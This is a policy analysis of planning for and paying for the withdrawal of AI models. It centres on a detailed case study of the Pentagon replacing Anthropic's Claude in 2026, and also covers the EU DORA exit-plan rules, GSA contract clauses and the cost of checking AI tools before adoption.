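The resistance delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by only six months. In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and in February it removed the model again. That percentage understates users' attachment, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o.

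### Planning for withdrawal in advance

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed that developers of the most capable models prepare to restrict or withdraw them after release. A developer could block certain users, limit usage, remove a feature or shut the model down. They recommended that developers assign a team to plan for these measures and get customers to agree beforehand that they may be used. Developers must also keep control of access, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

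Such a plan helps a developer act quickly, but its customers still need another way to work. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare one since January 2025. If an outside computing service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document and test the plan, identify alternatives, and have a contract that requires the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

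This duty covers a rented language model if the model supports such a function. It would also have helped the insurer in the earlier example, because a yearly test might have shown which teams and procedures relied on its claims-sorting component while there were still few of them. But a firm can satisfy the duty by planning to switch to another supplier's model. It would then depend less on one supplier but still have nobody who could do the work without AI.

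American agencies have weaker obligations. Vought advises them to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in, but that passage doesn't require such terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, went further in autumn 2026, after the federal order against Anthropic. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a new GSA contract clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time and requires the supplier to give notice within seven days of a change that materially worsens the model's performance or safeguards.

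The right to suspend a model is easy to write into a contract but may be expensive to use. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order. If removal cost $800,000 on a $2 million order, the supplier would pay $500,000 and the agency the other $300,000, which gives the agency a reason to keep the system. Without a limit, though, suppliers might charge more or refuse to bid.

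### The cost of restricting AI early

Every month of checks before launch delays the benefits of a good system. Vought makes much the same argument, telling agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back useful AI. Some of the losses could be serious, since Veterans Affairs uses high-impact AI to help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Judging by Sweden's MASAI trial, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer breast cancers if it started using AI a year later.

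Agencies may also already be too cautious. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and concluded that a risk-averse culture slows adoption. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported in 2025, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Whether an agency should check a tool before adopting it depends largely on how long the check takes. Suppose a good tool would save the agency $20,000 a month. A bad one would lose it $30,000 a month for a year before anyone noticed, then cost $140,000 to withdraw, a total loss of $500,000. A three-month check that always identifies a bad tool would cost the agency $60,000 in lost savings if the tool is good and avoid the $500,000 loss if it is bad. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is bad is above about 11%. If the check takes 15 months, the lost savings rise to $300,000 and the chance must be above 37.5%.

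These figures leave out harm to people outside the agency, and counting it would strengthen the case for checking. They also assume the agency can learn what it needs before launch, but tests may not show how staff will react to a model's errors.

A small pilot can show how staff react to a tool and provide some of its benefit in the meantime, while most staff continue to work without it. M-25-21 allows such pilots, but an agency can also call a tool it already uses a pilot, as ICE did with its licence-plate tool. To prevent this, OMB could require agencies to register a pilot before it starts, with a maximum number of users and an end date.

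## Removing Claude from Pentagon systems, February to October 2026

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and gave the military six months to replace them. The order arose from a dispute over permitted uses, not from a finding that the model was unreliable. Few American agencies withdrew an AI system because it lacked safeguards. The Pentagon case can help measure what it takes to withdraw a model, but it can't show whether this withdrawal made anyone safer.

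Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not do reliably. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" and said that a supplier's restrictions on a critical tool could put troops at risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

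Anthropic, the supplier, was the one that raised unreliability in the dispute. It wanted to keep a restriction partly because of a weakness it knew about, and the Pentagon chose to withdraw the model rather than accept the restriction. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

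American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar contracts that month, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), so the money doesn't explain why the military came to depend on Claude in particular.

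Claude's advantage was that people could use it for secret work. The military keeps such work on classified networks, where software needs special approval to run. Anthropic was the first AI company to get that approval, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In February 2026, those networks had only two large generative models, and Claude was the only one in the most capable class.

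A defence official told Defense One that one key reason was that Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud service, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Much as in Arthur's model, a small early advantage helped one product pull ahead, but here the need for security approval held rivals back, as well as the choices of earlier users.

In March 2026 Air Force Times carried a Reuters report, based largely on anonymous officials and contractors, that described what people had built with Claude. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the contractor Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps to target weapons, contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. Pentagon developers had created agents to sift through vast amounts of data, and staff widely used Claude Code to write other software. The $200 million agreement was less than eight months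 old when Trump ordered the withdrawal.

Claude was less integrated into some of the military's work. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and had not connected it to weapons. An analyst who asks a chatbot for summaries can switch to another fairly easily, without the rebuilding and testing needed to replace Claude in an automated workflow.

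The Pentagon did not know how extensive each kind of use was. Just before the order, it was reportedly asking its commands how much they relied on Anthropic, and afterwards it told contractors to check their own reliance and report back. The US health department had the same problem. On March 2, as it prepared to disable Claude, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Both departments were looking for the undeclared consumers that Google's engineers had warned about in 2014, after the decision to withdraw Claude had been made.

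Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon, which the order gave more time, was still using Claude in the war with Iran in late March. This difference suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude more than the Treasury did, but it doesn't prove it, because the Treasury's managers may have accepted a large loss.

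### How long people expected it to take

Before the order, a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The forecasts in the table come from Defense One, Air Force Times and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

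| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, February | Three months or longer until the military again had so powerful a model on classified networks | The Pentagon was still testing replacements after three months |
| The same people | Perhaps twelve months or longer to replace what Claude did | Use of Claude ended after about seven months |
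| A defence official, February | More leading models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, before summer | ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31 |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, March 17 | More than a month to start moving off the products in use in Iran | About 90% of the move was complete by September 10 |
| Joe Saunders, head of a contractor, March | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system that replaces an old one | Use of Claude ended after about seven months |

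*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports the June tests, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports the late additions to the portal.

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

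According to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The article attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude, although October 5 was about five weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon therefore finished slightly later than it had planned, but nearly five months sooner than the most pessimistic forecasts implied.

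Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. If a few systems accounted for most of the use, 90% of systems could represent nearly all of it or only a small part.

Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Palantir still had parts of the software to rebuild in mid-March, so if he was right, the job took no more than about four months. The pace varied between services. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* that the Marine Corps had already decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven.

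### Why the longest forecasts were wrong

Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system. The Pentagon could often keep the system and change the model inside it, which may need less approval. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. The magazine itself reported that the harder part was reworking everything people had built around the old one.

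The Pentagon also had two unusual advantages that a hospital wanting to replace a sepsis model lacks. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, so the search for a new supplier was short. Because the instruction came from the President, many people probably gave the work higher priority.

Some of the forecasters may have had reason to exaggerate, since anyone who wanted to prevent the order would have stressed how hard the move would be. Michael, who had recommended against Anthropic, had just as much reason to stress how well it went.

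Legal uncertainty, as well as technical work, took up part of the seven months. On March 26 the California court suspended the order but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For much of the spring, then, staff could reasonably wonder whether Claude would have to be removed at all. The Pentagon might have finished sooner if the decision had been settled.

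### What the move cost

The reported burden of removing Claude was mostly time and lost work. Nobody quoted in the coverage gave a total cost in dollars. The $200 million agreement doesn't indicate that cost, since it set a limit on what Anthropic could earn.

Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Defense One's sources expected operators to have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new models behaved as the military expected.

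Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild some of the surrounding software. Its Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had the money and a strong reason to do this quickly. A small contractor with one product built on Claude would have found the change harder.

In March, some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing the job by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. An official described the change as wasteful. This fallback was slower, but the coverage has no details on how much slower or how many people had to use it.

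Developers stood to lose the agents they had made, and many were frustrated at losing Claude Code. A senior official acknowledged the frustration but said developers shouldn't rely on a single tool.

Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, known as negative flips. A missed one might be in an intelligence summary. She expected the risk to be highest early on and among the people who had customized their work most. Neither she nor the Pentagon offered figures to test this forecast.

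Contractors disagreed about what the removal cost them. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups told the appeals court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and said that members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. But the groups were supporting Anthropic's case, and part of their complaint was that nobody could tell which products the ban covered. Clearer instructions would have prevented the costs of that confusion.

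Lockheed Martin, one of the largest defence contractors, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). This was a prediction, made within a week of the order, when the company had good reason to reassure the Pentagon.

### Staff who delayed the move

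Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay too, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, one official said, no one wanted to end their career over the issue.

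Delay was a reasonable bet in March because a deal still seemed possible. On March 4, a day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed the company's chief executive about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Three weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some government leaders privately wanted Anthropic's AI and that sources on both sides saw a way to a deal.

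Suppose moving a team's work to another model now would cost $100,000. If the team waits and the two sides settle, it pays nothing. If they don't, the team has to hurry, and the move costs $130,000. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a settlement is above about 23%.

If the team keeps building new workflows with Claude while it waits, and this raises the later cost to $200,000, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a settlement is above 50%. The staff the technologist described were still building new workflows, so their dependence was growing, like the insurer's in the earlier calculation, even after the order to end it. A manager who can't make staff switch models immediately could at least forbid them to build anything new on the old one.

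Some contractors considered a more careful option, which was to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly if the Pentagon reversed its decision. This costs more at first, but it keeps Claude available to them while the dispute is unresolved. The courts still hadn't settled the case in November, after Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it.

Reuters spoke to too few people to show how common deliberate delay was. The delay can't have been decisive, since the Pentagon had moved most of its work off Claude by September. Staff resisted because they liked the tool. People who must give up a component they know is unreliable might resist less, or they might resist just as much if they had learned to work around its errors.

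### Whether the replacements were better

Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok faster than either. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Both may have been right at the time, because the models changed in the six months between. Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude those users remembered. A fair test would give the same tasks to each company's newest models, including the Claude model the Pentagon would have had by then. Michael offered no such test, and he was defending his own decision.

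A less satisfied US official told Vincent in September that a paid Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, though METR's experiments give good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup of GenAI.mil, which offered no API, no way to build agents and no connection to email. Claude might have done no better under the same limits.

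Michael also said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, because any model can fall behind its rivals. This is his most convincing point, and even people who opposed the withdrawal could accept it. The Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers in 2025, but only one leading model was available for classified work. Contracts with other suppliers therefore gave no protection until their models were approved for the same work.

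Keeping two models ready takes time and staff. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, and each approved model needs tests, connections and people who know how it behaves. That effort is probably worthwhile for a system that helps to target weapons, but for a tool that summarizes routine documents, a few weeks of manual work during a change may take less effort.

### Replacing one language model with another

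The Pentagon never had to do all of this work without AI for long. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the company had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Most teams could keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. The only reported case of staff working without a language model is the use of spreadsheets in March, and those staff may still have had other AI tools for some of the work.

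The seven months therefore measure how long the Pentagon took to change suppliers. To stop using language models altogether, it would have needed enough people to read, search and summarize by hand, and the case doesn't show whether it still had them. Having several suppliers may make it harder to discover whether staff can manage without models, because managers will rarely see them try if one model is always available when another fails.

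The Pentagon could still learn more by comparing units that lost Claude in March with units that kept it until September, measuring how long the same tasks took and how many errors supervisors found. If the early units did worse for a few weeks and then recovered, most of the difficulty was in learning a new tool. If they recovered only when a replacement model arrived, their staff could no longer do the work as well by hand.
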